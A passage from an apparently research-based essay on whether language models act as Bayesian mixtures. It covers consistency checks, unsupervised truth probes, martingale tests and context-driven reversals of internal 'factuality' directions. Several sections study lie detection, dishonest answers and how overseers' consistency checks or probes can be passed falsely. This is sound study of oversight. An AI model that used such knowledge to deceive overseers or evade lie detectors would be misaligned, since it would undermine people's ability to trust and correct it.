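Inferring a lie from an inconsistency requires a further assumption. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect dishonest answers, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That is plausible for a person who has to invent a story and remember it, but a mixture can contradict itself without any intent to deceive.

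### Whether consistency is evidence of truth

A forecaster that gives every question a probability of 50% passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the "But", conditional and double conditional checks. On the news questions, those three correlated best with accuracy, which suggests that checks are more useful when they are hard to pass without knowing anything. In chess, a program that rated every position as a draw would pass all the checks that Fluri and colleagues used.

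Paleka and colleagues reply that passing many different checks should be difficult without a consistent world model. That seems right, but a consistent world model can still be inaccurate.

How much a passed consistency check should reassure an overseer depends on what other kinds of system would also pass. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system reports the truth as best it can, a 30% chance that it coherently simulates a mistaken person, and a 20% chance that it is muddled. The first two kinds of system pass a set of checks 90% of the time, and a muddled one passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system is truthful rises to 61%, and the probability that it is simulating a mistaken person rises to 36%. The probability that it is muddled falls to about 3%, but the odds between the other two stay the same because both pass equally often.

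Muddle was probably common among the models of 2024, and ruling it out is useful. Consistency's correlations with accuracy are the best evidence that it is worth measuring. For comparison, errors on a standard general-knowledge test had a correlation of only 0.55 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. But Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they acknowledge that part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models do better on both.

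Forcing a system to be consistent is a stronger test of the connection. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 work out the negation of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers to the prices the arbitrage trader would set. After four rounds of this with negation, the average negation violation fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the average violation of the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131 and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Repeated corrections with the expected-evidence check roughly halved the average violation over all ten checks, and the Brier score improved to 0.173. Overall, though, Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy.

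The trader's profit guarantees an improvement only in the total score over the related questions. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 90% and its negation 50%, and the correction changes these to 75% and 25%. The total logarithmic score improves by 0.22 whether or not the event happens. If the event happens, the first forecast has become worse and the second has improved by more, so someone who cared only about the original question would have done better with the uncorrected 90%.

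Later work suggests that forecasting and consistency can improve together. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on the ten checks for a model with 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. Average violations fell by 75% on the "and" check and by 67% on the consequence check, although consistency under negation got worse. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple checks. One required the model to rate a bitcoin price above $220,000 as no more likely than a price above $200,000. Both checks compare outcomes listed under a single event, where the relationship is easy to see.

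A forecaster can still give inconsistent probabilities when it answers related questions separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search. Its probabilities for an event and its complement had an average squared error of 0.047, equivalent to their sum missing 100% by about 22 percentage points. They trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise all the probabilities together. This reduced inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% when the model didn't see the reasoning. The reasoning probably helps because, unlike the probabilities alone, it shows which of two conflicting forecasts has better support.

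### Searching for truth inside a model

Consistency can also guide a search for what a model knows but doesn't say. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and adds the answer "yes" to one copy and "no" to another. The language model reads both, and a small classifier called a probe looks at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way. From these, the probe produces a probability p⁺ that the "yes" version is true and a probability p⁻ that the "no" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

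(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could make the first term zero by giving 50% to everything. Neither term requires anyone to supply the right answers.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy such conditions. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias. Putting a series of wrong answers at the start of the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed high, at 83.8%.

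Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking a property unrelated to truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, the probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. A probe that accurately reported a mixture's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would have a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, so it gets a worse score than a probe that tracks an arbitrary property.

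The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked whether movie reviews were positive and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer.

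Farquhar and colleagues expect many features to behave like truth, because predicting text from the internet requires tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. This conflicts with one defense of the method, which is that there will be only a few such features, so people can list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Having many seems a serious problem for any mixture that has learned from human text. Each set of beliefs may be fairly coherent, so adding more consistency conditions wouldn't necessarily single out the truth.

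The original method adjusts the activations so that the probe can't just detect whether the text ends in "yes" or "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then assumes the next most prominent difference is truth. The paper proposes grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately. This may remove a distracting word, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining features is the truth.

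### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer notion of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives true-or-false labels to a large set of statements. It looks for labels that a pretrained language model can predict from one another:

score = α × Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled statements) − number of contradictions.

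Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. The method starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a model that Wen and colleagues trained on these labels was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. In another test, the model identified which of two blog posts a man had written about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. These results are good evidence that coherence can bring out knowledge that human supervisors lack.

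Wen and colleagues answer Farquhar and colleagues by arguing that predictability supplies what logical consistency alone lacks. Removing the penalty for contradictions did little harm on TruthfulQA, but the penalty was crucial when the model compared the helpfulness of two responses. Without it, the method almost always gave every comparison the same label.

Suppose the model is a mixture of two hypotheses about what the labels mean, one that "true" means true and another that it means what most people believe. If the hypotheses disagree about several statements, the model can identify the right hypothesis from all the labels but one and predict the remaining label with certainty. A set of labels that follows either hypothesis gets a perfect score for predictability. Which set the method finds depends on the search, and probably on which hypothesis has more weight at the start.

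*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to its answers across contexts, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description under that model. It proves that maximizing coherence helps when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the data well. That assumption is reasonable for grade-school arithmetic but much less certain for questions on which people are confidently wrong.

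Wen and colleagues demonstrated the limit with poems. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model. Their method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem indicated this rule.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several coherence-based methods, including a relative of this one that needs less compute, on harder material. When statements differed in both factual accuracy and political leaning, most of the methods found the political leaning even when prompted for accuracy. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same label or when some questions had no definite answer. Combining several predictors helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues found no method that was reliable on any of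 these challenges.

### Repairs and their costs

Testers can prevent many false alarms by keeping the evidence fixed, for example by asking each question in its own copy of a conversation. The predictor's weights are then the same before every question, but the wording of the questions still differs. Fluri and colleagues tried to remove this difference by having models restate each question in a standard form before answering. It didn't help, and GPT-4's rate of strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 14.4%.

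Asking all the questions in one prompt lets the system base every answer on the same text. But it also lets the system coordinate its answers, so their agreement may add little information. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile forecasts without special training, the reconciled forecasts were perfectly consistent, but their Brier score was 4% worse than that of the originals.

Asking for probabilities avoids contradictions that come from rounding or sampling, but a probability is harder to prove wrong. A single outcome can refute a flat "no" but not a forecast of 30%, so a tester needs many outcomes to judge the forecasts.

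If a system gives only sampled answers, a tester can estimate its probability by repeating the question and counting the yes answers. When the true probability is 50%, the share of yes answers typically misses it by about 16 percentage points after ten draws and 2.5 points after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested improved its Brier score by 6.6% and cut violations by roughly half. But more draws don't remove a shift that the question's wording causes every time.

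A tester can allow for such shifts by using the averaging test instead of requiring the same answer in every context. The mixture in the merger example passes because its two answers imply 68% and 52% chances that the merger goes through, which average to its original 60%. However, the tester needs a representative set of contexts and the probability of each.

Correcting the forecasts themselves quickly becomes expensive. One round of arbitrage corrections with all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model for each question. Each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49, because every related question needs its own related questions. Paleka and colleagues estimated that, with GPT-4o-mini, each question would cost about two cents for one round and $2,500 for four. Yuan and colleagues' method avoids this repetition, but it handles only three kinds of logical relationship, which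 someone has to specify in advance.

None of the repairs to the checks prevents false passes. A system that coherently simulates a mistaken person still passes, even if the tester holds the evidence fixed, asks for probabilities and averages the answers. Yuan and colleagues addressed accuracy directly by training their model on the outcomes of past questions as well as on consistency. An overseer can't do this where outcomes are unavailable, which is where consistency checks are most attractive.

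## Whether language models update as a mixture would

A mixture can fail a consistency check without being wrong, but a language model's failure can be excused this way only if its probabilities change roughly as a mixture's would. There is good theoretical reason to expect that they might, because developers first train language models to minimize log loss on text, and when the text comes from many sources, the mixture over those sources has the lowest log loss.

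### Why training favors a mixture

Suppose each training sequence comes from source i with probability wᵢ, and that source produces the sequence x with probability νᵢ(x). Nobody tells the model which source it is reading. Overall, x turns up with probability Σᵢ wᵢνᵢ(x), which is the mixture ξ(x). If the model gives x the probability p(x), its expected log loss in bits is

Σₓ ξ(x) log₂(1/p(x)) = Σₓ ξ(x) log₂(1/ξ(x)) + Σₓ ξ(x) log₂(ξ(x)/p(x)).

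The first sum on the right is the same for every model. The second is the model's excess loss, η. It can't be negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, so −η ln 2 is at most Σₓ (p(x) − ξ(x)), which is zero. η is zero only if p and ξ are identical. The best possible model therefore gives exactly the mixture's forecast after every opening that can occur in training. Li and Teng say this account of how models adapt to their context comes from earlier work, including a 2019 paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues.

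The coin described earlier lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. After one head, the mixture gives another head a probability of 82%, and its expected loss on the second flip is 0.68 bits. The expected loss would be 1 bit for a model that ignored the first flip and predicted 50%, and 0.72 bits for one that assumed the likelier coin and predicted 90%. Training on many such sequences therefore pushes a model toward 82%, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

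Each source's weight here is its share of the training data, whereas the Solomonoff predictor weights programs by their length. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed bringing the two weightings closer by training networks on the output of programs with limited length and running time.

The argument concerns only the forecasts, so a network could match the mixture without storing anything like a list of sources. It also covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train most chatbots on human feedback or on rewards for completing tasks, and the proof does not imply that the resulting model stays close to a mixture.

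### What a small excess loss can hide

No actual model has an excess loss of exactly zero. Li and Teng asked how bad the forecasts can then be on one particular source. They use the same total squared error as Solomonoff's theorem, and their η is the excess loss over the entire sequence, not per symbol. For a source with weight w, the exact mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w). The approximate model's total error is at most

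ln 2 × (√log₂(1/w) + √(η/w))².

When w is small, the term η/w dominates. If w = 2^−20, about one in a million, and η = 0.01 bits over the whole sequence, then η/w is about 10,500. The limit is about 14 for the exact mixture and about 7,900 for the approximate model, so the guarantee is weaker by a factor of more than 500.

Li and Teng show that errors of this size can occur, using what they call a rare-prefix construction. (The one-in-a-million opening in an earlier section was a small example.) Suppose the source always produces the same sequence, which starts with an opening no other source produces. The mixture then gives the opening a probability of 2^−20. Now suppose a predictor copies the mixture, except that its next 10,485 forecasts after this opening are all 50/50. Each of these adds at most one bit of loss, and only if the opening occurs, so together they add at most 10,485 × 2^−20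 bits to the expected loss, which is just under 0.01. On that source, however, the predictor makes every one of these bad forecasts, each with a squared error of 1/2, for a total of about 5,200.

Averaged over the sources by weight, the extra error is at most η ln 2, or about 0.007. To see why, fix the text so far, and let νᵢ, ξ and p be the probabilities that source i, the mixture and the model give to a particular next symbol. Since ξ is the average of the νᵢ by posterior weight, the cross terms cancel and

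Σᵢ wᵢ(x)(νᵢ − p)² = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)(νᵢ − ξ)² + (ξ − p)².

The model's average error is thus the mixture's error plus the gap between the model and the mixture, and η limits the total gap. The error of 5,200 on the rare source adds only 5,200 × 2^−20, or 0.005, to the average.

A benchmark that samples sources in the same proportions as the training data would barely show the problem. Other tests fall in between. If a family of sources makes up 1% of the training data and a test uses only that family, the model's extra error, compared with a mixture built for that family, is at most about 9. Li and Teng therefore suggest giving important but rare material a larger share of the training data.

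An η of 0.01 is very optimistic for a language model. If a model's loss is 0.001 bits per token higher than the mixture's, η reaches 1 bit after 1,000 tokens. The theorem then limits the squared error on a source with weight 2^−20 to a value over 700,000, but the squared error over 1,000 tokens cannot exceed 2,000 for any model. So for such a model, the theorem guarantees nothing about the rare source.

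### Networks trained on known sources

Nobody can list the sources of real text, so nobody can compute the mixture that a language model is supposed to match. Researchers avoid this by training small networks on sources they invented.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, in three such settings. In the simplest, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, with each ball put back before the next draw, and the network predicts the next color. The network might learn a memorizing predictor, which is a mixture over just the D urns in the training data, or a generalizing predictor, which is a mixture over all possible urns. The generalizing predictor gives each color a probability in proportion to one plus the number of times it has appeared so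 far.

Suppose training used two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and a sequence so far has 11 red balls and 9 black ones. The memorizing predictor gives another red a probability of 89%, because two more reds than blacks favor the first urn by 81 to 1. The generalizing predictor gives it 55%. Both are exact Bayesian mixtures, and which predicts better depends on whether the balls come from a training urn or a new one.

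The memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the training data, so training should end there. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that with a moderate number of urns, the transformers behaved more like the generalizing predictor at first and moved to the memorizing one later. The more urns there were, the longer this took. Their explanation resembles Solomonoff's method applied to the training process itself. The simpler predictor starts with more weight, and the more complex one overtakes it by fitting the data better. After N training steps, the log-odds in favor of the memorizing predictor are

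γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where ΔL is its advantage in average loss, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the complexities by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' behavior, and the resulting average of the two predictors matched the networks very closely. In a setting where the networks had to learn linear relationships, it explained 97% of the variation in their predictions.

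In this formula, the weights of the two predictors depend on training and stay fixed while the network reads a sequence. As a result, a network that averages two coherent predictors can be less coherent than either. With the two urns above and equal weights, it gives red-red-black a probability of 6.7% and red-black-red 6.4%, although each predictor on its own gives the two orders the same probability. A proper mixture would shift its weights as the balls were drawn, and would also give both orders the same probability.

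In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested whether networks can extend Bayesian updating to cases missing from their training. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols, a cause and its two effects in shuffled order. The symbols came from three separate alphabets, in which an effect matched its cause 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For one alphabet, the networks never learned to predict the cause after seeing both effects.

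With a match rate of 80%, one positive effect makes a positive cause 80% likely, and two make it 94% likely. In the alphabet with the missing cases, the networks inferred correctly from one effect. After two agreeing effects, they became more confident, but not by enough. Their error on the missing cases was about ten times their overall error, though still far below that of random guessing.

Mohammadpour and Franke also identified how the networks did this. One direction in a network's activations encoded which way the evidence pointed, and a later step scaled up that signal according to the number of effects observed. Pushing the activations along that direction changed the forecasts for the cause and the remaining effect together, much as Bayes' rule requires. They caution that the results don't transfer directly to large models. Still, the networks fell short where training gave them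 no feedback, which is where Li and Teng's argument allows the largest errors.

### Coin flips and the price of order

Full-sized language models are harder to test, because researchers need a task for which they know the right mixture. Coin flips are a convenient choice. The right mixture averages over the coin's possible biases, and the order of the flips shouldn't matter.

A model that predicts one token at a time automatically has the general martingale property for its own future text, because its probability for a later token is the average over everything it might write in between. Falck and colleagues therefore tested the narrower version, under which the next flip and any later flip should have the same probability.

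Falck and colleagues showed each model 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. The model then repeatedly generated either 25 or 100 more flips, and they compared the results with those of an exact mixture. The models ranged from Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-4. Most models passed over 25 flips, and GPT-4 was the main exception. There were more failures over 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve instead of flips, every model they tried except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of patients described in words, where having a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%.

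Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as they saw more flips. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips.

They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. Their results show that these models, all now old, were not using the mixture over coin biases. But the results don't rule out a mixture over the sources of text, because such a mixture fails this narrower test if order matters in some of its sources. The internet contains many zeros and ones that didn't come from coin flips, such as those in computer code and people's attempts to write random digits, so a perfect predictor of that text would sometimes expect a pattern.

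Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests and ask how much the failures cost in log loss. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 coin flips, or 256 draws from four symbols, and compared the forecast of the next one with that of an exact mixture. The model with 7 billion parameters had an excess loss of 0.020 bits on the flips and 0.039 on the four symbols. For the model with 14 billion, the figures were 0.011 and 0.022. (Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into each prediction, so that no symbol had probability zero.)

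These figures include every kind of error, so Chlon and colleagues derived a formula to separate out the effect of order. Suppose someone shuffles the examples many times and averages the model's forecasts. Then

average excess loss of one order = excess loss of the averaged forecast + J,

where J is the price of having to pick an order. It is never negative, and it is zero if order makes no difference. Averaging over orders brought the models to within 0.001 to 0.005 bits of the exact mixture after 256 examples. Most of the excess therefore seems to come from order, although one can't simply subtract these figures from the earlier ones because they measure the gap in the opposite direction.

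The order effects come from the information that tells a transformer where each token is. Small transformers trained without this information gave the same forecast for every order, to within rounding error. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position count for each example in the 7-billion-parameter model, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21. The same change ruined its performance on a task where the first example mattered most, so removing this information isn't a general remedy.

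A low excess loss might only mean that the models count well. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared them with a non-Bayesian predictor that gives each symbol a probability equal to its frequency so far. After a single head, it gives another head a probability of 1. After four flips, the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.13 bits closer to the mixture than to the frequency predictor, and after four draws from four symbols it was 0.76 bits closer. By 256 examples, the mixture and the frequency predictor make nearly the same forecasts, so the evidence that the models do more than count comes from short prompts. Even on short prompts, the models were about as close to a rule that adds one to each count as to the mixture, but that rule is itself a Bayesian mixture with a different prior.

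The order of the examples mattered little on a standard test of general knowledge. Chlon and colleagues shuffled eight example questions in 16 ways for each of 1,200 test questions. The probability of the right answer typically varied by 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over the orders left accuracy at about 70%. Order mattered much more when the model had to answer from a set of retrieved passages. Averaging over the order of the passages reduced the Qwen model's loss by about 0.15 bits per token, but reduced the loss of a Llama model of similar size by only about 0.014.

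### How far apart two answers can be

A model's answers can disagree widely even when its average excess loss is only a few hundredths of a bit. Suppose the exact mixture gives an event a probability of 60%, while the model gives it 70% under one ordering of the examples and 50% under another. The model's average excess loss is 0.031 bits, which is within the range that Chlon and colleagues measured. An overseer who asks about the event under the first ordering and about its negation under the second could get answers of 70% and 50%, which add up to 120%.

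This is possible because log loss is nearly flat around the best forecast. If the right probability is P, a small error of size d costs about

d²/(2 ln 2 × P(1 − P)) bits,

so an error half as large costs only a quarter as much. In the other direction, Chlon and colleagues prove that a low excess loss limits how far apart the forecasts for two random orders can typically be. An excess of 0.011 bits allows a typical gap of up to 12 percentage points, and 0.039 bits allows up to 23.

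Averaging over a whole text hides even more. If one token in a thousand is an answer with an error of this size, the error adds 0.00003 bits per token to the average loss. If a question's exact context has probability q, the excess loss after it can be as high as η/q, so rarer contexts allow larger errors. An overseer's question follows a particular document and conversation, and that exact context may well never have appeared in training.

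A low excess loss shows that a model is rarely far from the mixture on the kind of text it trained on, so large errors on common questions are unlikely. But it describes the model's average forecast, and gives very little information about whether two particular answers are consistent with each other. Even a model that matched the mixture exactly would give different answers after clinical and chatty wording, as in the wet-hair example.

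### Asking the same question again

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coin flips. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. They could read the probability of every option directly from the model before each answer.

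The averaging test works well here because the average probability of each option, taken over many runs, should stay where it started. On a set of commonsense questions, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. They suggest that later forecasts stay stable because a longer list of past answers gives the model information about how varied its answers are.

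The model settled on worse beliefs than it gave when asked once. On the commonsense questions, it was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% after a long list of repeated answers. Starting the list with one answer from an ordinary, separate conversation raised this to 74%, and starting with five raised it to 78%. These initial answers also greatly reduced the drift, but with five of them the model's stated probabilities matched its actual success rate less well than with none.

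Kim and colleagues also trained the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones. Combining this training with the five initial answers made the model's probabilities slightly more accurate on the commonsense questions than asking directly did. Results on other question sets were uneven, and they conclude that reducing drift doesn't reliably improve a model's probabilities. A model's forecasts can stop drifting because it has settled on a wrong answer.

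### Predictable changes of mind

Models now often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their apparent confidence changes as they do. *Martingale Score* applies its regression, in which a coherent reasoner has a slope of zero, to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The questions came from forecasting sites, a forum where people ask others to change their views, and the review of conference papers. A separate language model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported a claim.

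When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, so strong initial beliefs tended to get stronger. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the forum questions. At a slope of 0.103, a 50-point gap between two initial beliefs is expected to widen by about five points with each step of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. But when two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the slopes was statistically distinguishable from zero, and most were slightly negative.

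On forecasts, larger slopes went with less accurate predictions. The paper didn't establish this for the conference reviews, and suggests that the acceptance decisions may be too noisy to show it.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose experiments over ten rounds to find the best chemical recipe or protein, and saw the results after each round. All five overreacted to the results, which gave negative slopes. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones.

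Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. Suppose a model's belief is a steady 50%, but the first reading of it happens to be 60%. The next reading will be 50% on average, so the belief will seem to have fallen from a high value when nothing changed. Such random errors push the slope below zero even for a coherent reasoner. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction. The same flaw would have made the positive slopes in *Martingale Score* too small, so random misreading can't explain them. Systematic misreading might explain them if models tend to open cautiously and state their real view only at the end, because their beliefs would then seem to strengthen even if their probabilities never moved.

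The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. In the first set of experiments, the models mostly reread their own arguments, while in the second they received new data. Models may become more entrenched in the first situation and overreact in the second.

A negative slope doesn't prove that updating is incoherent either, because the martingale property concerns only what the reasoner itself expects. Someone who starts out too sure of a favorite recipe will, on average, lose confidence as real results come in, even if every update follows Bayes' rule. Akke and colleagues partly address this with a version of the task that replaced the chemical ingredients with the names of cars, trees and animals, so the models had no knowledge on which to base a favorite. The slopes were still negative in that version.

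## Whether language models' answers shift with context in this way

A mixture's answers change when the context favors one source over another, even if the context contains no evidence about the question. Language models' answers also change with context, sometimes a lot. The cause is harder to determine, because systems that work differently could produce many of the same changes.

### A direction for "factuality"

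The most detailed evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its internal activations as well as its answers. They gave the model yes-or-no questions on general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Each question appeared twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and they recorded the activations as the model processed the answer. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the activations whether the answer was factual. The regression defines a direction in activation space, and an answer's score is the position of its activations along that direction. Because the researchers supplied the answers, they could also score ones that the model would never have given.

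The "factuality" direction cleanly separated true from false answers to questions it hadn't been fitted on when there was no earlier text in the context. Lampinen and colleagues then told the model it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. After that, the false answers scored higher than the true ones. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way, also reversed. The "factuality" direction had probably captured something like "the answer expected here", which normally coincides with the truth because developers train chatbots to be accurate.

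For the remaining experiments, they therefore included opposite-day versions of the questions when fitting the direction, so that it had to separate true from false whether or not the model's behavior was reversed. They summarized the results with a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the true and false answers, then

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

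For example, a question whose true answer scores 3 and whose false answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative total means the false answers lie on the "factual" side overall.

### Conversations that reverse it

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centers in the body, according to some traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic and stayed roughly the same for general facts. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern.

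| Questions about | No context | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The "correct" answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute, which is one reason to give more weight to the chakras conversation. That conversation also lowered accuracy on questions about the model itself, such as "Are you a large language model?", which makes sense if the model was continuing to play a god.

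Several variations support this reading. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin flipped much as it had with the replayed script. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even when the model had supposedly written them at a user's request. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the scores for questions on that subject. Adding a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the model criticized its earlier replies, moved the scores partway back.

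The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and did not establish the mechanism. They interpret the changes as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows.

### Roles that leave the facts alone

In other experiments, a model could play a role without much change in its internal representation of the truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as Darwin, who believed some things that are now known to be false. A prompt describing the character was enough for the model to identify as that character every time. But the prompt hardly changed how a truth probe scored the character's false beliefs. The one difference was that it lowered their scores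 slightly less than those of other false claims on the same topics.

Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character had little effect either. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned models defended these beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would also have accepted. They often gave up the false beliefs while staying in character.

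Deeper training had larger effects. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other areas. After this training, false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities scored 0.28 higher, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

These results seem to conflict with those from Gemma. The length and content of the context may explain the difference better than whose turn the text appeared in. Lampinen and colleagues used whole conversations in which the model appeared to commit itself to strange claims, often about itself, while Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used descriptions of characters and short biographical exchanges. Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues placed the answers in the model's,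 but moving the statements to the model's turn did not significantly change the results.

The choice of probe also matters. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models. Half came from characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Earlier probes mostly distinguished the characters' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones. But the two kinds of answer came with different instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same description of the character.

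The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the last column, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it.

| Probe's training material | Separate instructions | Same character description | True answer breaks an instruction |
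|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked "Did you lie?" after its answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe: the same kinds of statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The older probes in the table had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The new probe avoided this because its training data included questions where the false answer was the one that followed instructions. It scored at least 0.900 in both persona tests on all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, whose "factuality" direction had flipped.

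Lampinen and colleagues had used a similar remedy when they added the opposite-day questions, yet their direction still flipped. The new probe may have learned a better direction, or long conversations may disrupt it too. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and left long conversations to future work.

*Truth-value judgment in language models*, a 2024 study of truth directions, found that text irrelevant to a sentence's truth could considerably change its score. There may also be more than one truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some directions distinguish true from false across many subjects, while others work only in particular ones. If so, a conversation could reverse one direction without reversing another.

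### Debate, persuasion and reading

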